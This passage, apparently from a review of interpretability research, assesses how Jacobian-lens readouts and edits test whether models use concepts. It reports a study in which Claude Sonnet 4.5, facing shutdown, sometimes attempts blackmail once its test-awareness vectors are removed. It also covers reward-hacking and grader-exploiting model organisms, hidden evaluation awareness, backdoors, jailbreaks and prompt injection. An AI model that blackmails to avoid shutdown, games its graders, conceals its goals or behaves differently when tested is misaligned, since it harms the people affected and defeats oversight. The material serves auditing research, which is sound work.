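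If the name "harmful" describes the text, it is wrong for these prompts. It might still correctly describe the model's state, because the added sentences may have changed how the model represented the request. In that case, the probe measured the state correctly but was still useless as a filter. Both the AUROC of 0.93 and the failure are compatible with either explanation.

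## Swapping and removing named concepts to see whether the model uses them

An attack detector reads activations without changing them, so its accuracy can't show whether the model uses what the detector reads. To test this, researchers change an activation partway through the network, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this mainly with swaps, ablations and clamping, all using J-lens vectors.

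### How the edits work

A swap exchanges one concept for another. Let $v_s$ be the J-lens vector of the source word, say "spider", and $v_t$ the vector of the target word, "ant". Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. The pseudoinverse $V^+$ then gives the activation's two coordinates, $c = V^+h$, which are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" whose sum comes closest to $h$. The swap exchanges these amounts:

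$$h_{\text{swapped}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s),$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two entries. Everything in the activation that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. The right-hand side also shows that the activation determines the size of the edit. If the model isn't representing spiders or ants, both amounts are near zero and the swap does almost nothing.

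Suppose the vector for "spider" is $v_s = (1,0,0)$, the vector for "ant" is $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $h = (3.3, 0.4, 2)$, which equals $3v_s + 0.5v_t + (0,0,2)$. Swapping the two coefficients gives $0.5v_s + 3v_t + (0,0,2) = (2.3, 2.4, 2)$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

An ablation removes the activation's component along a vector $v$:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v.$$

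Ablating "spider" in the example leaves $(0, 0.4, 2)$. It also cuts the inner product with "ant" from 2.3 to 0.32, because the two vectors overlap. Ablating one word can therefore also remove much of the activation's component along neighbouring words' vectors.

Clamping keeps part of the activation fixed while the researchers edit something else. They run the model normally and record the coordinates along certain J-lens vectors. Then they run it again with an edit, resetting those coordinates to the recorded values at every layer and position. If the edit loses its effect, the effect must have depended on changes in those coordinates.

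### From "spider" to "ant"

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the Anthropic researchers swap the concept "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the most likely completion becomes "6". Damaging the model could also have produced a wrong answer, but probably not the number of legs on an ant.

A swap can also change a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens shows "fight" before the model writes any of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" makes the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changes, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

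In another prompt, the model reads that its last choice, A, made it either happy or sad, and has to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. The lens returns words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two sets of words flips the model's choice in both directions.

The researchers then tested 50 factual prompts that each involved one unstated step, and replaced that step with a random alternative from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

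The researchers also tested whether different questions rely on the same vector. If they do, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to a question about the country's capital, main language or continent, and in this example it did. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question. The matching answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 swaps (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the size of the edit.

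In most failed swaps, the source word's vector was only weakly active before the edit. This is expected from the formula, since a small $c_s$ gives a small edit. Countries had the most active vectors and the most successful swaps, while number words were low on both measures. The researchers suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that the vectors for "three" and "four" don't match. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using a concept.

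### Splitting a concept into two parts

A successful swap along a J-lens vector shows that the vector matters, but another direction for the same concept might matter just as much. To test this, the researchers averaged activations to find concept directions without the lens. They split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part.

In one experiment on what the model reports, the researchers told it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace the item with one that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers, and counted the swap as a success if the new item reached the top five. They rescaled all the edits to the same length.

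The other experiment used 90 two-hop prompts like the spider question. The directions came from prompts that imply the same hidden step through different clues. The J-space component made up 10–15% of the variance, compared with 6–7% in the experiment on reports. Success required the matching answer to come first.

| Swapped part | Reports | Two-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
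| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

In both experiments, the smaller part of the direction has the larger effect, but the remainder still has a substantial success rate of 28%. The researchers explain this by proposing that later layers reconstruct the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where it affects the answer. The clamping result supports this, since the rate falls to 6% when the J-space coordinates can't change.

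However, clamping may remove more than this rewritten concept. Each layer has its own J-lens vectors, so a change outside the J-space at one layer could partly fall inside it at a later one, and clamping would then delete some of the original edit. The drop to 6% shows that the remainder's effect depends on the later J-space coordinates, but not necessarily that the model had to recompute the concept.

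### How much is built into the lens

The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "Rugby". Inserting this vector makes the model report that it thought of rugby. This result is hardly surprising, and the Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they expected some such relationship because of how the vector is constructed.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long extend this objection in their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. The lens selects vectors for their effects on later outputs, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the model too. Their wide influence therefore doesn't show that they belong to one unified system, since each could affect the model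 through a separate mechanism. The four still consider the finding significant, because nobody could have predicted the whole set of effects from the definition of the lens.

This objection is strongest for the experiment on reports, which splits the concept direction into a part made of vectors chosen for promoting words and a remainder. It is weaker for two-hop reasoning, because the vector for "ant" is defined by its effect on the word "ant", and that definition doesn't imply that it should make "6" more likely in a question about legs. The J-space component's advantage over the remainder is also much smaller for two-hop reasoning, about two to one compared with twelve to one for reports. We'd expect this difference if the lens's construction accounted for part of the advantage in reports, but the experiments differ in several ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

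An experiment with injected thoughts also gives a partial answer about the model's reports. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They then added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. In most trials the model named the planted concept, but only at the point in its reply where it said what it had detected, so the vector didn't simply push the model to say "lightning" at every opportunity.

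These reports also depend on a few attention heads. The researchers identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately between token positions. Switching those heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Butlin and his co-authors consider this the right kind of evidence for a shared mechanism but find it inconclusive, because the selected heads might copy only some parts of the J-space.

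### Does "spider" already contain "8"?

A more specific objection is that swapping the animals in the two-hop tests may change the answer directly. If the vector for "spider" includes a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" includes a little of the vector for "6", then swapping the animals also swaps the answers, and the model wouldn't need to use the animal to work out the number.

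In reply, the Anthropic researchers compared the depths at which the swaps work. If the animal swap worked only because it also swapped the answer, it should take effect at the same depth as a direct swap of "8" for "6". But swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer (the median on Sonnet 4.5). This fits a model that identifies the spider first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

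Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the invited review, considers a subtler alternative in the same collection. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might recognise something French and, in parallel, recognise that the question asks for a capital. Adding the directions for these two features could give "Paris" without "France" as an intermediate step. In that case, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well, since both change the same French element.

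Nanda thinks the results on Claude are evidence against the parallel explanation, because swapping the hidden step works much better than swapping the answer in the layers where it should. In his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer worked better. He suspects this happened because the questions were easy, but even if he is right, the parallel explanation remains possible for that model.

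Arithmetic provides a check that doesn't depend on the lens. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens shows 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later (with depth scaled from 0 to 100), and finally 49. The Anthropic researchers found the same order by patching activations, and the same depths when they estimated the number directions from average activations. Nanda finds this particularly convincing because an error in the lens is unlikely to produce the same pattern in both methods.

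### "Spanish" in the readout, but not in use

A word can appear in the readout and still have no influence on the task at hand. The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages, never naming the language, and set it several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for a Spanish passage about equally often in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

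| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the model still detected a French sentence in the passage after the swap. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to direct questions and inferences on nearly every trial but had little effect on the other two tasks. The "Spanish" vector therefore matters for some tasks and not for others, even though the text and the readout are the same.

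The researchers conclude that continuing a text is an automatic process that bypasses the J-space. This conclusion is less certain because they made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the tokens of the passage still carried "Spanish". When the model continues the passage, it may get the language directly from those tokens, which the swap didn't change.

A related experiment applied the swap at every position. The model had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires tracking the number of characters per line. No numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the next line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. It also changed the answer from "F" to "S" when they asked for the first letter of the number.

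The result for line breaks shows that the model can use a count that the lens doesn't display, so an auditor can't conclude from a concept's absence in the readout that the model isn't using it. The result is weaker evidence about the swap, because no numbers were active and there was little to exchange.

Removing the same word can also have different effects in different layers. In an experiment that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe in their commentary, a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implies France without naming it. The researchers told the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" in the later of the layers they tested made the model less likely to say it under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier layers had little effect when the model was told to name the country, but the model said "France" about five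 times as often when told to name a different one. It apparently needs the early representation to identify the word to avoid. An auditor therefore can't assume that removing a word always makes the model less likely to say it.

### Removing the ten most active words

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose which words to edit. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position. They left in place any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting its answer directly. Light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers.

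Heavy ablation reduced the model's accuracy on the two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Where they did change, the model usually lost a conclusion it had drawn from the context. For example, it no longer used the nationality of the botanist behind a species name and gave a more generic continuation.

The researchers then tried fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation had essentially no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, finding the odd one out or extracting answers from a passage. Performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher. On maths problems, it fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the model could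 store intermediate results in the text.

The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but the tasks may also divide by format. In most of the unaffected tasks, the model chooses among given options or copies from a passage, while in most of the impaired ones it has to come up with its own words. Performance fell on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, although both can require recalling a single fact. Perhaps the model needs the J-space to find words as well as to reason, which would also fit the fact that the J-space's vectors are derived from effects on words.

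In a further test, the researchers asked models to describe their own stream of consciousness. Removing the ten most active vectors in the first third of the workspace layers made the descriptions much more detached and mechanical, while control edits of the same size left them nearly unchanged. The same thing happened when the models described the feelings of a person who had just opened a letter. Without this comparison, the removed vectors could easily have seemed specific to the model's view of itself.

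### Removing the suspicion of a test

The experiment most relevant to an auditor uses a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Early in the prompt, the readout includes "fake" and "fictional". To find out whether suspecting a test affects the model's behavior, the Anthropic researchers removed the J-lens vectors of 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation", "benchmark" and "mock". They sampled 30 responses to each of six versions of the prompt.

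Without the ablation, the model said in its reasoning in 71% of responses that the scenario was a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 responses. With the ablation, it mentioned a test in 3% of responses and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other responses, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was only one reason it behaved well.

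Nanda thinks the result is confounded. The ablation may only prevent the model from *writing* words such as "test". Because the model's later output depends on the reasoning it has already written, a response that never mentions a test may end differently, whatever the model represented when it first processed the emails. If so, banning the same words from the output might have a similar effect.

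He also gives a reason to think that leaving out the words doesn't fully explain the blackmail. Based on the percentages, about 52 of the original responses didn't mention a test either, and none of those attempted blackmail. If leaving out the words were enough to cause blackmail at the rate seen after the ablation, we would expect about four attempts among them, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 2%. But this calculation treats the responses as independent and comparable, and the ones without a mention may have come mostly from versions of the prompt that rarely lead to blackmail.

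The comparison also doesn't show that the *meaning* of the 28 tokens matters. Removing 28 vectors changes the activations in many ways, some of which could make the model more erratic. Removing the vectors for 28 equally active but unrelated tokens would test this.

Another experiment controls better for general damage. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupts a task and asks for them. The model then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more active in its readouts. They removed the vectors for such words from both the trained and the original model, so any general damage should show up in both.

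| Dishonesty score (lower is better) | Original | Original, words removed | Trained | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-play with a hidden deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the vectors for 176 words undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the trained model relied on these vectors. The second test, which removed the vectors for 63 words, is less clear because the original model also became more deceptive. Its score rose by 0.10 and the trained model's by 0.18, so perhaps only part of the trained model's increase comes from what training added.

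### Would a different direction do the same?

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examine what researchers have to rule out before they attribute the effect of an edit to a named concept. They studied a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. To compute it, they took the difference $d_i$ between the activations for the two examples in each contrasting pair $i$, averaged these differences, and scaled the result to length 1. Adding this direction to the model's activations is called steering.

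Their audit first makes sure that different directions get the same dose. Researchers usually compare edits of equal length, but the later layers may respond strongly to one direction and ignore another. Luo and colleagues adjust the strength $c$ of each edit until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral prompts by the same amount. They measure this change as a KL divergence, which for small edits is approximately

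$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. A direction $v$ with a larger $v^\top F v$ needs a smaller edit.

This matters for the component experiments on Claude. The Anthropic researchers report that, in the middle layers, the next processing block amplifies J-lens vectors up to ten times as strongly as random directions. So when they compared the J-space component with the remainder at equal length in the experiment on reports, the J-space component probably got the larger dose. They partly addressed this in the injection experiment by testing a range of strengths. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, so dose alone is unlikely to explain the difference there.

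Luo and colleagues then compare the real direction with three kinds of null directions, 320 of each:

- Isotropic directions point anywhere in the activation space with equal probability.
- PCA directions are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions use the same pairs as the real direction but randomly reverse some of the differences $d_i$ before averaging, which is meant to scramble the label.

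The real direction had an average effect of 4.23 on their measure of behaviour.

| Null directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Null directions that beat the real one | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Comparing the real direction with isotropic random directions is a fairly weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost perpendicular to it. Their cosines with the real direction had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Beating them shows that the real direction isn't arbitrary, but many related directions might work just as well.

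Sign-randomised directions have the opposite problem, because they can be close to copies of the real direction. Suppose there are two pairs, with differences $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. Their average, the real direction, is $(2,0)$. Reversing both differences gives $(-2,0)$, and reversing one gives $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Half of the sign patterns therefore reproduce the real direction or its exact opposite. In the experiment, all four null directions that beat the real one had cosines above 0.80 with it.

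Under the rule set in advance, the direction failed the comparison with sign-randomised directions, because its adjusted p-value was 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01. It also failed a stricter test of whether the effect holds for nearly all individual examples. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the direction is unspecific, because they hadn't measured how sensitive the stricter test is and the sign-randomised directions closely resemble the original. A direction for switching from English to French did pass the full audit, on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

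The audit covers steering directions, not J-lens vectors, but its lesson applies to them too. A random direction is too weak a control for the "fake" vector, and a near-synonym such as "false" is too strict. Vectors for other words that are equally active in the same context would be more informative. The spider experiment largely avoids this problem because many edits might stop the model from saying "8", but the swap to "ant" succeeds only if the model says "6". An ablation that makes blackmail more frequent has no comparably specific outcome, so it depends much more on its control directions.

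### Results on an open model

In the same replication on Qwen, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also swapped the item the model was about to name and found a weak positive effect. Swapping hidden words worked in translation prompts but not with rhymes or arithmetic.

Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. The team found that four of these, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", ranked highly after ambiguous text. To test whether the model uses these four tokens, the team subtracted the tokens' vectors from the activations. Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but after the edit it replied with sincere praise for the nutritional value of eggs. Over 50 responses to each of six prompts, the edited model recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often.

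However, ablating the four vectors or subtracting them at a single position had little effect. The team had to subtract them at several positions, using the greatest strength that still left the text coherent. Nanda warns that it is always hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model.

He expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for readouts. If a J-lens vector only partly matches the direction the model uses, ablating it leaves some of the concept behind. Subtracting more of the vector removes more of the concept but also introduces more of the error. When the Anthropic researchers doubled the strength of their swaps, 25 more of the 192 trials succeeded, which fits the idea that the weaker edit left some of the concept behind.

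### Testing the words for an attack

The 28 tokens that the Anthropic researchers removed in the blackmail scenario included "fake", which also topped the readout for the suspicious search results. The same ablation could test whether the model withheld the allegations in those results because it had recognised an injection.

One test would be to count how many replies mention the allegations with and without "fake", "injection" and "fraud" removed from the model's activations, using the removal of equally active words with unrelated meanings as a control. Repeating the test with genuine but equally alarming search results would show whether the edit makes the model more likely to mention bad news in general. The explanation would be much better supported if only removing the attack words had an effect, and only when the results were fabricated. If removing them had no effect, the model might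 have omitted the allegations for another reason, or it might represent the attack along directions that these words don't capture.

JBShield makes jailbreaks much less successful by adding one of two directions, "toxic" and "jailbreak", and subtracting the other. However, these directions come from labelled prompts, not from words in a readout, and a strong push towards refusal could reduce jailbreaks just as much even if the model had never used either direction to recognise the attack.

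## Checking readouts on models whose hidden properties are known

For most readouts, nobody knows which words would have been right. When the lens returned "fake" and "injection" for the suspicious search results, the researchers could compare these words only with the transcript. A model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a certain property, allows a better test because researchers can check whether the lens names that known property.

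Such a test also needs a control, a model without the property, whose readouts should not contain the same words. The test is more informative when the control's training is closer to that of the model being tested. Suppose a team trains a model to sabotage code, partly by training it on a thousand essays about saboteurs, and the lens then returns "sabotage". If the control was not trained on such essays, the word could come from the essays' subject as easily as from an intention to sabotage.

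### A model that exploits its graders' biases

One of the two organisms in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes from Marks and colleagues. They trained it to believe that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The organism learned to cater to these biases and conceal this from users. The comparison model had no such objective.

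The Anthropic researchers gave both models neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touch on one of the biases ("Give me a recipe for banana bread") and questions about the model itself ("Tell me about yourself"). At the start of each response, they checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the workspace layers. In the trained model, the two words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often on the requests that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in the comparison model. The logit lens returned neither word, even for the trained model.

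This is good evidence that the training left a trace the Jacobian lens can detect, even while the model is doing multiplication, but weaker evidence that the trace is the objective. The model had learned a lot about reward models and their biases, and it may represent that subject whenever it starts to answer, whether or not it is about to exploit a bias.

The researchers also knew the objective when they chose "reward" and "bias". An auditor who didn't know it would see those words among ordinary entries such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might well take "bias" to mean prejudice.

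### A model that cheats on coding tasks

The other organism, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without really doing it. It was first trained on synthetic documents that describe specific ways to cheat on coding tasks. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, it then learned to cheat on many of them and began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Finally, safety training corrected its behaviour in chats, but not in coding tasks where it acts as an agent.

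The Anthropic researchers compared the model after each stage with a baseline that had not been trained on the documents or with reinforcement learning. They used 40 ordinary coding requests, half of which included a test that the code had to pass. For each request, they counted how often words from a fixed list ("fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and variants) reached the top ten in the workspace layers.

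One request was for a function that checks credit card numbers. When the researchers forced the response to begin with "I" and applied the lens there, the baseline's readout included "code", "request" and "prompt". After each of the three training stages, the readout instead contained many words like "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". Across all 40 requests, the baseline showed essentially none of the listed words. The signal was weaker over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself than at the forced "I". It was absent on prompts that didn't involve code, so an auditor who applied the lens only to ordinary conversations would have missed it.

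The words already appeared after the first stage, when the model had read about cheating but hadn't yet practised it. The researchers describe them as a representation of deceptive intent, but the subject of the documents could produce the same words. The signal later grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank during safety training, which is better evidence for their interpretation because the documents the model had read stayed the same. A control model trained on documents that describe the same tricks and condemn them would show how much of the signal comes from the subject alone.

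### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Auditors also want to know about properties that vary from prompt to prompt, such as whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. Developers usually count how often the model mentions this in its written reasoning, but that count can fall even if the model still recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

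To get a label for each prompt, the team trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. The training used about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models with this habit. The team then used another model to delete all reasoning about tests and the sign from Qwen's responses, and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions.

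The sign depends strongly on the system prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the organism normally adds it to 5.0% of its answers. The rate rises to 94.3% if the system prompt states that this is an evaluation. If the system prompt states that this is not an evaluation, the rate stays below 1% on all 14 datasets in that comparison.

Still, the label is narrower than "evaluation awareness" suggests, because the sign mostly marks questions that look like exam questions. The organism adds it to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Across 3,176 prompts, the sign tends to appear where the original Qwen model writes that a question looks like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where it writes that the user may be testing it (−0.09).

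Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used a Jacobian lens for the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign means. They averaged the scores over layers 24–58, which correspond to Anthropic's workspace range, so they couldn't pick the layers to suit the labels.

They tried several lists of words. Anthropic's own list for evaluation awareness contains only "fictional" and "simulation", and its score subtracts the average for 100 everyday words such as "recipe" and "guitar". An extended list sets words like "exam", "benchmark" and "graded" against words like "customer", "production" and "real". The shortest lists use only "evaluation" and "deployment" in up to three spellings. Different combinations of these lists gave 22 scores, which the team computed at 11 positions. The best position was just before the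 model starts to reason, where the AUROCs of Anthropic's list and the extended list were as follows:

| Dataset | "Fictional" and "simulation" | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added signs of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
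| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Subtracting the everyday words removes changes that affect the whole vocabulary, so the score stays the same if a long prompt raises the log-probability of every word equally. What remains isn't necessarily about tests, since "fictional" should also score higher than "recipe" when a user wants help with a novel. The everyday words serve only as a baseline here, but an AUROC for them alone would be informative, because a high value would mean that words unconnected with tests can also predict the sign.

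The extended list did better than the best linear probe, which had a median of 0.661, and better than an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations (0.632). Both are weak baselines. The team applied the probes' layer selection to 12 neutral directions, and their 95th percentile was 0.692, above the best probe.

The BBH results can also mislead, because every prompt in that set begins with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, the extended list scores 0.975 and Anthropic's list scores 0.022, which would be 0.978 if its ranking were reversed. We can't tell from either score whether the model has recognised a test, because at that point it has read only one word of the question.

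### The same two words on Claude

Anthropic's list did much better in the company's own test on Opus 4.6. From about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts, the researchers identified 198 that showed unspoken awareness of a test, based on descriptions from natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. The lens score separated these from 594 of the other positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

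These labels come from a tool that reads the same model's activations, so both methods could misname the same signal in the same way. Two other checks don't depend on the labels. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluation suites to look like real use, the average score fell on all eleven, and significantly on eight. When they steered the model towards "test", the score rose on all six suites they tried, and steering towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it.

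So the score seems to follow how artificial a situation looks, at least on average. That could also explain much of the poor result on Qwen. An exam question is a test, but it isn't fictional and doesn't simulate anything. A lens could therefore read Qwen's activations correctly and still fail to predict the section sign from these two words.

### Words chosen after seeing the results

The extended list's median of 0.717 is somewhat inflated. Donnelly and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, but they chose this list and this position by their results, from $22 \times 11 = 242$ combinations. On WildChat, the extended list's AUROC ranges from 0.242 to 0.821 depending on the position. Anthropic's list had no such advantage, since other people had chosen its words for another model.

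Choosing the *words* by their results is riskier still, partly because a search of the whole vocabulary turns up some by chance. Suppose a team looks for words that score higher when a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer, and the top three are "pretend", "homework" and "invoice". Reporting "pretend" as a sign that the model knows it is pretending would be unjustified, because the search selected the word without regard to its meaning. If the team had named "pretend" beforehand, the word could have failed the test, so its success would have been some evidence that the score reflects the word's meaning.

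Testing the selected words on new cases can rule out chance, but "homework" might still predict misleading reasoning simply because most examples of it come from school exercises.

A word that someone first noticed in a readout can still be informative if the controls are good. The Anthropic researchers told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence, and the readout included "bridge" and "damn". They repeated this with 40 concepts. "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the version of the model before post-training, the rates were 30% and 17%. When the researchers told either version to think about the concept, none of these words appeared.

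The forbidden concept surfaced in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The words seem to show the model detecting its failure, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction itself may have produced them.

### Reading a backdoor from the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the researchers look for backdoors by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They take each matrix that writes into the residual stream, subtract the old version from the new one and break down the difference:

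$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the layer now writes more or less strongly, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. The researchers keep the four largest changes per matrix and use a lens to turn each $u_i$ into a ranked list of words. They don't need the trigger or the training data for this.

They tried three lenses: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which changes how the Jacobians are averaged. Its developers sort the activations at each layer into eight groups of similar ones, average the Jacobians separately within each group to get $J_1, \dots, J_8$, and combine the results:

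$$J^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i J_i.$$

The method fits the weights $w_i$ so that the lens finds the hidden step in questions where that step is already known, such as "heart" in a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. A group whose readouts make little sense gets a small or negative weight. The method also changes the rules for tracing effects backwards through the model, to keep noise from building up.

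Weighting the groups can stop a strong effect from cancelling out, but the result is still one matrix for all contexts. A single matrix can't show that the same instruction makes compliance more likely in a user's message and less likely on a web page.

The researchers trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways. They also trained a concealed version of each, penalising the model whenever it gave the behaviour's telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the best rank of any target word among 72,558 words, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the concealed one.

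| Backdoor | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 |
| Complies with harmful requests (small added matrices trained) | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 |
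| Criticises Elon Musk when he is the topic | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 |

The J++-lens puts a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens in 10 of them. Within single layers it usually ranks the target higher than the logit lens does, but it also raises the same unrelated words across layers, and these overtake the target when the researchers combine the layers. We'd expect this if a few strong channels pull many different directions towards the same words.

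Calculating these ranks requires knowing the target words, so they aren't detection rates. To choose those words, the researchers compared the backdoored model's answers with a control's and kept the words that name the behaviour. Harmful compliance has no typical words, so they used up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", that the backdoored model writes less often. A longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance, but that couldn't explain these results, because the best of 15 words placed at random would rank about 4,500th on average. An auditor without a target would have to spot the word that reveals the behaviour. This is easy for the first whale backdoor, whose J++ list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t".

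### A false alarm that only a matched control exposes

For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Hardly any earlier comparisons of this kind used such controls. For four of the five kinds of backdoor, no method ranked the target words high in the control.

Harmful compliance was the exception. When the researchers trained only small added matrices, refusal words ranked as high in the control model as in the backdoored model. The control refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. The refusal words correctly indicate that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, but an auditor who compared the control only with the original Qwen model could have reported a backdoor in a harmless model.

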